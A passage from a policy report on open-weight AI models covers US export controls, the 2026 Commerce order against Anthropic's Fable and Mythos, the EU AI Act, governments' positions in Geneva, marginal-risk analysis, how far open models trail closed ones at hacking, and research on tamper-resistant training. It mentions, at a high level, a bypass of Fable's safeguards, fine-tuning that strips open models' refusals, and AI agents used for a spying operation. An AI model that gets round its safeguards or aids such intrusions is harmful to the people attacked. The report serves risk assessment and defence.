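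Instead of backing global rules, the administration promotes American AI exports. In July 2025, Trump ordered a programme under which groups of American companies offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications. American diplomats have also warned against Chinese alternatives. In its April cable, the State Department told them to explain the "risks of utilizing AI models distilled from U.S. proprietary AI models" and to prepare for further action, TechRadar reported.

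The government then damaged its own sales pitch with the Commerce Department's order of 12 June against Anthropic, which banned foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company switched both models off for everyone because the ban also covered its own foreign employees. An American official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the letter imposing the ban (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, Bloomberg, 2026). The order went further than the rescinded diffusion rule, which had restricted only the export of a closed model's weights and not foreigners' use of the model.

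Officials told Anthropic they had acted after learning of a way around Fable's safeguards, which keep users from the stronger hacking abilities of the underlying model, Mythos. Anthropic replied that the technique worked only in one narrow case and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could be made to do similar things. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Ball pointed out that the same administration favoured selling advanced chips to China while keeping Britons from the best American models.

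The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, after first letting more than a hundred American companies and agencies use Mythos again. Anthropic began restoring Fable worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In return, the company agreed to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release and to work with other companies on a common scale for rating the severity of safeguard failures. Mythos remains limited to selected users, as it was before the order.

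Foreign customers lost access to Fable for less than three weeks. But they had done nothing to cause the cut-off, and no new law or treaty prevents another. That risk gives governments a reason to hold model weights of their own.

Such a government still depends partly on Washington even if it holds the weights, because it needs chips to run them. The November rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which American officials consider likely routes for diversion to China. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil are founding members of China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The rule largely exempts companies headquartered in the United States, so a Brazilian ministry that wants to run an open model may find it easiest to rent computers from an American cloud company. Washington could later order that company to stop serving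 the ministry.

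## What do European and developing countries want from open models?

The European and developing countries that talk about open models mostly welcome them, though for different reasons. Bangladesh wants cheap models that run on modest computers, Pakistan wants to depend less on foreign suppliers, and France wants to promote a French AI company. Egypt and Namibia also want safeguards against misuse. The European Union's AI Act, the main binding law on the subject, gives developers of open-source models lighter duties than other developers, unless a model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

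### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. These models can do many tasks, and other companies build them into their products. The rules also cover any Chinese company that puts model weights online for Europeans to download.

The Act has special terms for models under a "free and open-source licence". To qualify, a developer must let everyone use, change and share the model, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The developer can keep the training data and code private. The Act's definition of "open source" is therefore close to what the G7 ministers call "Open Weights AI", and less demanding than their definition of open-source AI.

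| Duty of the developer | Closed or restricted-licence model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
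| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model against theft and attack | No | No | Yes |

Lawmakers reasoned that a proper open release already gives regulators and other companies much of the information in the first two rows. But weights do not reveal what a developer trained the model on, so the duties on copyright and training content remain.

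The licence condition excludes some well-known models. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission ruled out models that developers charge for, as well as licences that forbid commercial use or restrict companies with very large numbers of users. Meta's Llama does not qualify because its licence makes companies with more than 700 million monthly users ask for permission. DeepSeek's MIT licence meets the condition, but the newest models from Alibaba and Moonshot probably would not, because both developers want a share of the revenue from companies that host these models.

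Under the same guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than about a third of the computing that went into the original, which hardly any do. This spares hospitals and ministries a lot of paperwork, but the rules also don't cover someone who removes a model's safeguards with a little fine-tuning.

### When the exemption ends

An open-source model loses its exemption when its abilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once training has taken more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the American diffusion rule. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the presumption should not apply to its model.

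A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters a model uses for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens it trained on. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 was built, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold, although V3 beat Llama 3.1 in many of DeepSeek's tests.

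A compute threshold can therefore miss a capable model whose developer trained it efficiently, as Chinese developers short of chips have had to do. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the models above it. The Commission would need to designate an open model before its release.

Some duties for systemic-risk models fit open-weight models better than others. Developers can test a model and reduce its risks before publishing it, but they can hardly report serious incidents involving copies they cannot monitor. Protecting the weights from theft makes sense only until publication. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, therefore lets developers stop protecting the weights once anyone can download them. It also exempts from this duty any model weaker than one already available for download. Mistral signed the code in 2025,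 while Meta refused.

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For an open model, such a demand would mainly affect official download pages and later versions. Models on the market before August 2025, including the original R1 and Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

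Spain's digital minister said in July 2026 that the EU had just amended the AI Act to ban sexual deepfakes and protect minors, according to *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' transcript of the opening plenary in Geneva. The revision began with a Commission proposal of November 2025 that would mainly have delayed the rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. The proposal did not change the exemption for open models.

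The Act will also apply in more countries as the EU grows. Moldova, a candidate for membership, is aligning its law with the Act, its ambassador said in the session on AI divides (United Nations transcript). The EU's representative told the Geneva meeting that EU legislation "only intervenes when the risk is too high or unacceptable", but he did not mention open models.

### Who wants cheap access

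About seventy governments and groups of governments spoke in the two plenaries in Geneva and in the session on AI divides. Fourteen of them, including China, spoke in favour of open models or open-source AI, and none spoke against them. These counts exclude the other thematic sessions, including the one on safe AI. The UN's transcripts come from speech-recognition software, and some speeches went through an interpreter first, so small differences in wording mean little.

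Bangladesh made the most specific request. Its representative asked for the least developed countries to get compute and frontier technology on concessional terms, meaning below the market price. In the same speech, the representative called for investment in "lightweight, affordable, resource-efficient, open-source AI models" trained on the languages and data of the global South, according to the United Nations transcript.

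"Lightweight" matters because a ministry in Dhaka could download Kimi K3 for free but would have to buy or rent expensive hardware to run it. Namibia's minister likewise asked for "lean models". Gabon's digital minister, Mark-Alexandre Doumba, argued that poorer economies cannot aspire to build AI the way the largest ones do, and saw more opportunity in smaller systems adapted to a region (United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications*). Doumba did not ask for open models in that speech, but small models that local developers can adapt are much easier to get if somebody publishes the weights.

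If a later agreement limited only the most powerful open models, Bangladesh could still get most of what it asked for, as long as developers were allowed to publish small models and use the large ones to train them.

Three ministers spoke of access in more general terms in the opening plenary, according to the United Nations transcript. Uzbekistan's minister wanted countries to share open-source models that improve education and healthcare. Qatar's minister wanted everyone to have access to models and open source, including in Arabic. The French minister, Anne Le Hénanff, listed open-source models fifth of five priorities, as a way to "democratize access" to AI.

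The director of an institute at the Russian Academy of Sciences wanted the UN to establish that open models and code should be equally accessible to every student and university. He spoke as a panellist, not for the Russian government. But the principle would suit a country under Western sanctions, whose researchers cannot count on buying American services.

### Who wants independence

Pakistan made the strongest political case for open models. Its representative in the divides session warned that the world was heading for "2 parallel AI ecosystems" in which most countries would have to take rules from others. The representative called open standards, data and models "the fair strategic equalizer" because they would let countries catch up quickly and still keep their right to choose. Pakistan also wanted emerging economies to help design the models, their tests and the safety rules (United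 Nations transcript).

The next day, Pakistan's IT minister, Shaza Fatima Khawaja, listed access to open-source models among the resources developing countries need, along with shared compute and support for data infrastructure. "Inclusion without investment is an empty promise," she said, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

Pakistan's request goes further than Bangladesh's. An open model can equalise power between states only if it is nearly as good as the best closed models, so Pakistan would lose a lot from a limit on open releases of frontier models. Open weights also equalise power less than the word "equalizer" suggests, because countries with more chips can do more with the same model.

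Lesotho's deputy prime minister said in the opening plenary that open software, data, standards and models can reduce dependency, lower costs and help countries adapt AI to local needs. Lesotho chairs the African Union's technical committee on communications, so its view may count for more than its size suggests. Its deputy communications minister said in the divides session that Lesotho had found data to be a bigger obstacle than compute, the one most people name, because most government records are scattered or unstructured. A ministry cannot fine-tune even an open model well on records like that.

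Ireland's government was one of the few to use the term "open-weight". Its minister of state, Niamh Smyth, said that open-source and open-weight models can widen access and support local innovation, language diversity and digital sovereignty. The government sees a need for alternatives to large American technology companies, even though several have their European headquarters in Ireland.

Brazil also wants independence, but it did not ask for open models. Its technology ambassador, Eugênio Vargas Garcia, told the divides session that perhaps two countries could master every layer of AI, from chips to applications. He described digital sovereignty as "a continuous process of reducing dependencies", in which a country finds several suppliers, builds its own alternatives where it has an advantage and negotiates technology transfer case by case. Brazil's 2024 national AI plan fits this approach.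 It provides about 23 billion reais over four years for projects that include a supercomputer and language models in Portuguese. A government with this strategy would treat an open model from China as one option among several.

UN agencies also sometimes want AI that does not tie them to one large cloud company, according to Katharina Frey. She runs ICAIN, a network supported by the Swiss and Finnish governments that connects researchers in Africa and elsewhere with supercomputers. She said that a programme ICAIN opened for the agencies in the spring of 2026 was "completely overrun".

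The Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which China and Zambia launched, also encouraged open models. Zambia's ambassador, speaking for the group, added that developers should obey the laws of every country where people use their technology (United Nations transcript). These two requests are hard to combine. The provider of a closed service can block a country or adjust the service to its laws, but a developer that publishes weights does not know where people will use them. Either the developer would have to comply with every country's laws, or users would have to be responsible for complying.

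### Who attaches conditions

Egypt's representative said that open systems can be "genuine equalizers" on two conditions, which governments should treat as a package. The first is governance that preserves trust, with safeguards against misuse that developers build in from the start rather than add after harm appears. The second is enough skill and infrastructure in the country to use what others have opened. Without these, he said, an open model "simply relocates the barrier from cost to capability" (United Nations transcript).

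Peru's representative, Diego Belevan, similarly said that open models could do a lot to close the divide if countries also build up their institutions. Otherwise, he said, the gap would only move from access to use. He wanted more training for civil servants in particular, since many public bodies that would like to use AI lack the tools and knowledge to introduce it.

Egypt has tried to meet its own conditions. It published Karnak, a national language model for Arabic, and applies national guidelines to the products built on it, including a legal assistant, a language tutor and healthcare tools. These guidelines can work for products inside Egypt, but they do not bind someone in another country who downloads Karnak and changes it. The risk may be small with a modest Arabic model, but the same guidelines would not contain a dangerous model.

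Namibia's minister, Emma Theofelus, wanted global cooperation to promote "responsible open-source AI models that empower innovation without compromising safety", according to the United Nations transcript of the second plenary. She was also concerned that AI-assisted violence against women threatens the progress Namibia has made. Ireland's Smyth said that governance must evolve as access to open models expands, but did not say how. Qatar asked for both open access and safe models, and warned that the dangers of insecure models cross borders.

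These governments agree that openness needs safeguards but leave others to define them. None named a test that a model should pass before release, or a capability too dangerous to publish.

Germany and Italy called for preventing harm in advance, though neither mentioned open models. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said that developers must build safety in from the beginning, and announced a national institute to evaluate advanced systems. Italy's state secretary, Alessio Butti, said that trust is built by preventing malicious uses, "not by chasing after them". Both arguments would support testing open-weight models before release.

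The Dutch minister saw openness as a safeguard. She said that open data, open source and transparency help citizens hold governments to account, and pointed to a public register of about 1,500 algorithms used by nearly 350 Dutch public bodies. This is a good argument about government uses of AI, such as checking benefit claims, but it has less to do with criminals who use downloaded models in private.

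Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab, a research group, pointed out a weakness in all these positions. She told the divides session that governments and funders in the global South routinely underinvest in oversight, including evaluation, rules for buying AI and incident reporting. Open weights make independent testing possible, but a country still needs people to do it. Aneja considers some dependency unavoidable and thinks the important question is whether a country can manage it on its own terms. She therefore wanted open, local tools for evaluating AI that people without technical training could use.

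### Who wants an industry

France has a commercial reason to support open models. Its best-known AI company, Mistral, publishes the weights of some models and sells access to others. In her Geneva speech, Le Hénanff named Mistral and France's low-carbon electricity as part of what the country has to offer. France also held the G7 presidency when the group's digital ministers proposed their labels for openness.

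Portugal has both industrial and linguistic aims. Its minister presented Amália, which he called the first open large language model built specifically for Portuguese culture. Companies, researchers and citizens can build on it in Portuguese, which has almost 300 million speakers. Portugal is also working with Spain to host one of the EU's AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training and running models (United Nations transcript). Pakistan offered to share its own "open-source-powered stack" with others.

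Switzerland has one of the most open national models, Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025 with its weights, training code and documentation of its data. Switzerland did not promote the model in Geneva, where Federal Councillor Albert Rösti spoke instead about human rights and international law, partly on behalf of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states that Switzerland chaired in 2026. Switzerland will have some influence over whether open models are on the agenda of the next AI summit, which it hosts in 2027.

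### What the other governments asked for

Most speakers talked about electricity, internet connections, computers, skills and money, and did not mention open models. The G77, the main negotiating group of developing countries at the UN, asked for technology transfer, voluntary funding and permanent support for capacity-building, but did not mention open models in its statement as delivered. Kenya came close to doing so when it asked for "safe and accessible models", though a company could meet that request with either open weights or a cheap subscription.

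Two governments described getting AI for their schools directly from American companies. El Salvador's vice-president said an agreement with Elon Musk gives every pupil in a state school a free AI tutor from xAI. Estonia's president, Alar Karis, said his country was too small to build its own platform and had worked with OpenAI and Google on a version for schools that discusses questions with pupils instead of simply answering them (United Nations transcript). Both countries got good access without running a model themselves, but they risk the supplier or its government ending the arrangement.

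Britain's minister, Seema Malhotra, described a different kind of help, in the form of 13 AI laboratories in Africa and Asia and tools in more than 40 African languages. Britain has shown more interest in testing open models than in promoting them, and its evaluators were among those who measured Kimi K3's hacking abilities.

India also did not mention open models in its speech, although five months earlier it had hosted the summit that endorsed open-source applications. Its finance ministry's Economic Survey of January 2026 came close to Bangladesh's position by recommending small models for specific tasks, on open and interoperable systems, instead of a race to build the largest ones.

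The Southeast Asian governments in the plenaries (Cambodia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore) did not raise the subject either. Thailand mentioned the guide to generative AI from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and offered itself as a testing ground for AI governance. Indonesia's minister summed up her country's position as "capacity before compliance" (United Nations transcript). Rwanda pointed to the declaration on AI that 49 countries adopted in Kigali in 2025 as a step towards common rules for Africa.

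This silence suggests that open models are a lower priority for most governments than Chinese diplomacy implies. It is weak evidence of opposition, because most ministers had only three minutes to speak, and one whose villages lack reliable power has more urgent things to say. Malawi's minister said such countries face an "impossible choice" between accepting unacceptable risks and being left behind.

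### Why middle powers fear losing open weights

Chatham House observes that many middle powers and developing countries depend on technologies "they neither develop nor fully control". Middle powers, such as Brazil, Indonesia and France, have some influence in the world but cannot match the United States or China in AI. If the US government cuts off a closed model, as it did in June 2026, a ministry in such a country can fall back on a good open-weight model it already holds.

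Open models can serve as insurance for these countries only if somebody keeps publishing strong ones, and most of the strongest come from a handful of Chinese companies. Those companies could lose their commercial reasons for publishing, or the Chinese government could stop them. MiniMax already reserves some of its M4 model's abilities for approved institutions in China.

The US government could also reduce the supply of open models. GitHub and Hugging Face, where most people find them, are American companies, and so are the largest cloud providers. Some measures that American officials considered against Chinese developers would have put pressure on companies like these. A Brazilian or Kenyan start-up that runs a Chinese model on an American cloud therefore depends on both the American and Chinese governments.

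A government would keep its old models and lose access only to later versions, but that loss would grow with time. An older model can still translate forms or summarise medical notes, but it is less useful for finding weaknesses in a country's computer networks when attackers have newer models.

Chinese companies are still releasing weights, but middle powers have little control over whether that continues. Qatar came closest in Geneva to asking for a guarantee of access, and no government asked the countries that supply open models to give notice before restricting access to them.

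States could also build a model together. Senegal's telecommunications minister, who co-chaired the divides session, said that small countries cannot build their own AI and should work on it as a region. Pakistan, Botswana and Zimbabwe supported the UN's proposed Global Fund for AI, which could help pay for the skills, data and computing power. But a leading model is expensive and must be replaced within months, so the states would have to keep paying.

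Governments can take this up at two meetings in 2027. UN officials expect the second Global Dialogue to meet in New York around 3 May, and the Swiss summit opens in Geneva on 21 June. Brazil's ambassador wants the two processes connected, because they currently have no formal link.

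## How much risk does publishing the weights add?

Publishing a model's weights adds the most risk when closed services block misuse well, no similar open model exists and potential victims have few other defences. It adds little when people could do the same harm with a search engine, an older open model or a poorly guarded closed one. Nobody has good measurements of the added risk for the strongest models, but researchers can estimate how far open models trail closed ones, which is usually several months. They can also test the protections that developers build in before release.

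### The marginal-risk test

American officials judged open models by their marginal risk in 2024, and DeepSeek now bases its release tiers on the same idea. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned it into a test. Researchers had been drawing opposite conclusions from the same facts. One could show that an open language model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and another could reply that the same information is on the internet. The test has six steps:

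1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, compared with older technology and with closed models.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk.
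6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and found six incomplete. Those six could still be right about the danger, but they did not show that open models had increased it.

The researchers also made two preliminary assessments of their own. They found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt open image models to depict a particular person and run them on a laptop. The marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws was low, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models on systems they knew better. This second finding dates from early 2024 and relied on the assumption, much less safe now, that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

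The comparison in step four also depends on how secure closed models are. Users sometimes bypass the safeguards, and attackers could steal the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers.

Kapoor and colleagues did not intend the test to settle whether to release a model. It does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, and it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

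### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose 1,000 people a month try to misuse a closed AI service. The service blocks 80% of them, so 200 get through. Outside defences, such as spam filters and up-to-date software, stop half of those, which leaves 100 harmful uses a month.

Now a developer publishes an equally capable open-weight model. A quarter of the 800 blocked users switch to it, and its safeguards do not stop them. Outside defences again stop half of these 200 people, so the release adds 100 harmful uses a month and doubles the total. As a formula:

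added harm = attempts × share blocked × share who switch × share that outside defences miss

The table changes one of these invented numbers at a time.

| Case | Closed service blocks | Blocked users who switch | Outside defences stop | Harmful uses without the open model | Harmful uses it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 25% | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| Weak closed safeguards | 20% | 25% | 50% | 400 | 25 |
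| Very strong closed safeguards | 99% | 25% | 50% | 5 | 124 |
| More users switch | 80% | 75% | 50% | 100 | 300 |
| Better outside defences | 80% | 25% | 90% | 20 | 20 |

The open model adds little harm when the closed service has weak safeguards, because most people who want to do harm have no need to switch. As those safeguards improve, the open model accounts for a larger share of the remaining harm. Total harm still falls, from 425 harmful uses a month with weak safeguards to 129 with very strong ones. It cannot fall below 125, because even if the closed service blocked everyone, 250 people would switch to the open model and half of them would get past the outside defences. Better outside defences reduce the harm from both kinds of model.

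The example leaves out people who go straight to an open model because they do not want a company to log their requests. It also counts a scam email and an attack on a hospital as one harmful use each. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, which would make the closed service worse at blocking harmful uses.

Nobody knows what share of blocked users switch to an open-weight model, because companies can count the requests they block but cannot see what those users do next.

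### Why the baseline matters

Later work has focused on what to compare a new model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes a "pre-AI" baseline, which is a world without modern AI (such as one with only the technology of 2023), and a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers do not consistently specify which one they use. With a post-AI baseline, each new model can look only slightly riskier than the last.

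In the invented example, suppose each new open model is a little better, so the share of blocked users who switch rises by five percentage points with each release. Each release adds only 20 harmful uses a month compared with the one before. After five releases, the share has risen from 25% to 50%, and open models account for 200 harmful uses a month instead of 100. Bengio and colleagues likewise warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

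Competition can increase the risk from publishing weights. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some companies' safety rules let them weaken their protections if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. If the rival later fixes or withdraws a closed model, the others can return to their old standard. An open-weight model lowers the standard permanently because its weights can't be withdrawn once they are published.

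OpenAI had to choose a baseline for judging risk before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that the company gave more weight than usual to the harm the release would add beyond what existing technology already made possible, because it could do little once the models were released. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and with closed models.

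*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model on one test of practical biology knowledge. The DeepSeek and Moonshot models did about as well, so gpt-oss added little beyond them on this test. The releases added more when taken together and compared with the technology of 2023, because several companies had made near-expert knowledge available for download.

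A government needs both measurements. The post-AI measurement helps show whether stopping a particular release would achieve anything, and the pre-AI measurement shows how much new danger people already have to defend against.

### How far open models trail closed ones

To estimate the lag, testers usually find an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and count the months between their releases. The estimate depends on what they test.

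In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, made the most detailed estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

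In the second kind of test, the models had to attack simulated computer networks on their own. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. It considers the network tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to improve their performance.

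The research organisation Epoch AI has published newer estimates. Its *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, puts Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index of cyber ability in October 2026. On Epoch AI's general ability score, which combines many standard tests, the best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, between January and May 2026. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

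The table adds some earlier estimates, including one from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

| Source and date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Epoch's index of general ability | 3 months on average |
| AISI, December 2025 | General performance, from outside data | 4 to 8 months |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Prominent benchmarks (standard tests) | Less than a year |
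| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Epoch's index of general ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | AISI's cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Epoch's index of cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

The two estimates that differ most both use Epoch's index of general ability. The caption of a chart by Bengio and colleagues puts open models about a year behind closed ones, while Epoch's own analysis a few months earlier put them three months behind. The difference is probably mostly due to how they calculated the lag. An average over many months can differ a lot from a comparison of the best models on one date, especially when closed models improve in jumps.

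The scores are also imprecise. Epoch gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with an uncertainty range of about 148 to 159. That range is wider than the average gap between open and closed models.

It is also unclear whether open models are catching up. AISI's estimate of their lag in hacking shrank between 2025 and July 2026, but Epoch's estimate of their lag in general ability grew slightly, from three months to four. Epoch's October figure for hacking is at the upper end of AISI's range.

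A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. This is compatible with AISI's figure of a four-to-seven-month lag, because the closed models had improved a lot in that time. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but also trailed the newest closed models by a wide margin, according to the policy organisation Aspen Digital.

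### What the lag gives defenders

The lag gives security teams with access to the best closed models time to find and fix flaws in their own systems before an open model with the same abilities comes out. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured. If open models lag by four to seven months, the first one of similar ability would come out between August and November. AISI warned, however, that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat those jumps.

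The time helps only people who can use it to prepare. A bank with a security team may get early access to a closed model and repair its systems within weeks, while a small hospital may keep running old software for years. Some harms also have no quick fix. No software update can protect people from fake sexual images, and developing a vaccine can take longer than seven months.

The lag delays the danger from open models but does not limit it, because open models that stay six months behind closed ones will still pass every threshold that closed ones pass. Attackers may also pay less for the same ability with an open model. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

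The size of the best open models offers some protection, as it does with Kimi K3. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Zhipu wrote with Concordia AI, argues that the risk of misuse of the largest models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. But this protection weakens over time. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

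### What developers can do before release

Users can fine-tune away an open model's refusals and leave out any separate filter that comes with it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Tse and colleagues add that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident, so a company that adapts a model for its customers may make it less safe without noticing.

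A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For some of the models, they filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data. A program flagged documents that contained terms from a list, and in one version of the method, a small AI model then reviewed the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

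The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but much worse on questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons. They also resisted the researchers' attempt to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 steps. Protections that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps, so filtering lasted more than ten times as long.

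The method has several limits:

- The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in front of them, such as a scientific paper. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the paper may not need the model much.
- A second protection, added after training, made the models worse at using such papers. But no combination of protections withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together.
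- Ten thousand steps is not a large amount of fine-tuning, and the attack took less than a day. The main obstacle may be good training data. The much less dangerous dataset in this experiment was part of a project that cost more than 200,000 dollars.
- The researchers tested small models with multiple-choice questions. They did not test whether a model could help someone carry out an attack.
- Filtering works better on specialised knowledge than on general behaviour, such as a tendency to write abusive text.

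The last limit matters a lot for hacking. A developer can remove most texts about dangerous viruses and still have a useful model, but a model that is good at writing and repairing software has learned much of what an attacker needs. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate such closely connected abilities. They also cite a test in which filtering did not work for gpt-oss, so its success seems to depend on the details of the method.

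Developers can also test a model as an attacker would use it. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned versions of it for harmful purposes and, according to Bengio and colleagues, reported that these versions did not reach its threshold for high risk. This is much more informative than testing only the version the company intends to publish. But the result shows only what OpenAI's staff could achieve with the methods of the time, and an attacker can keep trying for years with better ones.

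Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in five areas. They also checked what the developers of ten widely downloaded language models from 2025 reported about each area.

| Area | Number of problems | Examples of what researchers do not yet know | Models whose documents mention it for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | 3 | Which dangers filtering can prevent, and whether it works in many languages and for larger models | 6 of 10 |
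| Training models to resist tampering | 3 | How to make protections last without damaging useful abilities | 0 of 10 |
| Testing models after tampering | 4 | Which attacks to try, and how to test thousands of modified models | 1 of 10 |
| Releasing models in stages | 3 | Whether developers can keep part of a model private without making it slow or easy to reconstruct | 0 of 10 |
| Tracing models after release | 3 | How to mark a model so that it remains identifiable after fine-tuning | 0 of 10 |

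gpt-oss was the only model with reported tampering tests. Developers may have done more than they reported, and the count does not measure how well any method worked. It covers models from 2025, before DeepSeek published its release rules.

Developers have to filter training data before they train a model, so a developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model may have to retrain it at great expense, keep it closed or accept the risk. Because developers can do little after release, Tse and colleagues want them to set stricter limits for open models than for closed ones, to leave a margin for abilities that the tests missed.

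### What openness gives in return

The decision to publish weights depends on the drawbacks of keeping a model closed as well as the marginal risk of releasing it. Outside researchers need weights for much of AI safety research. Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers of closed models regularly retire old ones, after which nobody outside the company can repeat an experiment on them. Some research also needs a model without safeguards, for example to simulate how people behave online, including when they are abusive.

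Open models also help defenders directly. Tse and colleagues note that security teams can adapt them to their own systems and test those systems with the same tools an attacker might use. This partly offsets the added risk, and step five of the marginal-risk test is meant to account for it.

The effect of open models on the concentration of power is harder to measure. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it will refuse to do for all its users, whereas others can change what an open model refuses. Dependence on one closed model also creates a single point of failure, which Kapoor and colleagues compare to the security flaws found in 2018 in processors used in much of the world's computing. They caution that open models are unlikely to reduce concentration in the market for chips. Flaws can also spread widely through a few popular open models.

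Most of these benefits do not require the newest model. Researchers can learn a lot from a model that is six months old, and a hospital can use one for its records. Security teams are the main exception, since they need tools as good as their attackers'. Closed developers can give them early access, but then those companies, or their governments, decide which teams get it.

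## What misuse of open models has been found?

Criminals have used open models to attack computer networks and to make sexual abuse images of children. The evidence is much weaker for their use in fraud or by armed groups, and nobody has publicly confirmed that an open model helped in a chemical or biological attack. Even for cyberattacks, nobody has shown how many attackers ran a downloaded model themselves, rather than using the same model through a cheap online service or using a closed model.

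### Who can see misuse

A company that runs a closed model can check its logs, and several American developers publish reports on the criminals and spies they catch. Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* cites one of the best-known reports, in which Anthropic described a spying operation that AI agents carried out for a group it called GTG-1002. The agents mapped networks, exploited security flaws, moved between machines and analysed what they found. They ran on Claude, so Anthropic could see the activity and close the accounts.

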